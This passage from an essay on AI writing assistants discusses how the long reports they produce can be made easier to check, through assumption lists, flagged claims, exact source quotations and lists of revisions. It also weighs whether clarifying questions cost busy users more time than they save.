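OpenAI has also tried an editor called canvas, in which a person and the model could both work on a draft. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it dropped canvas from its GPT-5.5 models in May 2026 and moved the writing features into writing blocks in the chat. Paying users could keep canvas for a limited time with older models. Since the writing blocks took over canvas's functions and OpenAI published no figures on how many people had used it, the change doesn't show that shared editing had failed.

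### Making a long text easier to check

If the official is going to receive the whole report at once, the model can at least make it easier to review. The cheapest aid is a short list of assumptions, delivered with the report:

> This document is written for council members. It uses a budget of £2 million and a planning period of 30 years. Wall heights come from the 2023 survey. Pump capacities come from the manufacturer because the council's records don't include them.

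The official can read this in under ten seconds and may see at once that the budget is wrong. Otherwise, a reader would have to work out most of these assumptions from the text.

The model can also mark the claims it rates as least certain. Suppose 15 of the report's 1,500 claims are false, and the model marks 60 claims, including 10 of the false ones. At the 41 seconds per claim that Krishna and colleagues measured, the official could check all 60 in 41 minutes. Sixty claims chosen at random would contain fewer than one false claim on average. The benefit depends on how well the model chooses which claims to mark. If it marks 600, checking them takes nearly seven hours. Marking only 60 leaves five false claims unmarked, and the official will probably trust unmarked claims more than before.

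Links to sources help most when they lead to the exact passage. A link to a 200-page survey shows only that the survey exists, and the official still has to find the page with the wall height. If the model quotes the sentence it relied on, the official can compare it with what the model wrote in seconds, and a program can confirm that the sentence is in the survey. An invented quotation like the one in Deloitte's report would fail that test. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the figure is withdrawn in the next sentence.

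When a model revises a document, it can list its changes, search for every passage that depends on the new information, and name those it left unchanged. After the official moved the wall work, the model might write, "Chapter 4 still has the Mill Lane pumps off next summer. Should that move too?" The search may miss some passages, but an incomplete list of possible conflicts is still useful.

There is little evidence that any of these aids helps readers find more errors in long reports. OpenAI's guide presents source links as a way to verify a report but includes no test of how well readers do this. In the two closest experiments, highlighted source passages and bare search results did little to help people judge short texts. Neither experiment tested a list of assumptions or of unrevised passages. Such lists seem more promising because they give readers information that is hard to get any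 other way, whereas a link only saves search time.

Every aid also adds text to read. A history of the model's research steps could take longer to read than the chapter it supports, and an official who doesn't have time for the report won't have time for the history either.

### People who want the work done

Many people turn to an assistant because they don't want to be involved in the writing. Someone who asks for a report at lunchtime and comes back to four questions instead has reason to be annoyed, especially if the answers are obvious. An assistant that kept repeating its questions irritated even Wu and colleagues' participants, who had signed up to have a conversation.

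OpenAI appears to think its customers want fewer exchanges. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it advertised "less back and forth". The model can show a plan at the start of its answer, and the user can redirect it while it works, which OpenAI presents as a way to avoid additional turns. Two months earlier, OpenAI had shortened another model's default thinking time because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. That preference is indirect evidence, since someone who wants a quick answer about a recipe may still welcome a question about a flood report.

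Better evidence would be how often people edit a research plan before approving it. The guides from Google and OpenAI explain how to edit a plan but don't include these figures. The approval step is a formality if nearly everyone accepts the plan unchanged, but it prevents a lot of wasted reading if a third of users edit it.

The decision rule also doesn't show who loses time. Suppose ten officials each ask for a flood report, with the same 30% chance of a misreading. If the model asks all ten about the audience, seven lose two minutes because it would have understood them anyway, and three save 58 minutes each. The average saving is 16 minutes, even though most of the officials are slightly worse off. The three who benefit never see the bad report they avoided, so they may not appreciate the question either.

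The simplest answer to the objection is to let people choose. If the official writes "just do it, I'm in meetings all day", the model should follow that explicit instruction, write the report and send its assumptions with it. But it should not treat the instruction as a permanent preference. When the official returns the next week with a free morning and asks for a version for residents, the model can reasonably ask whether it may mention the homes in the east quarter.
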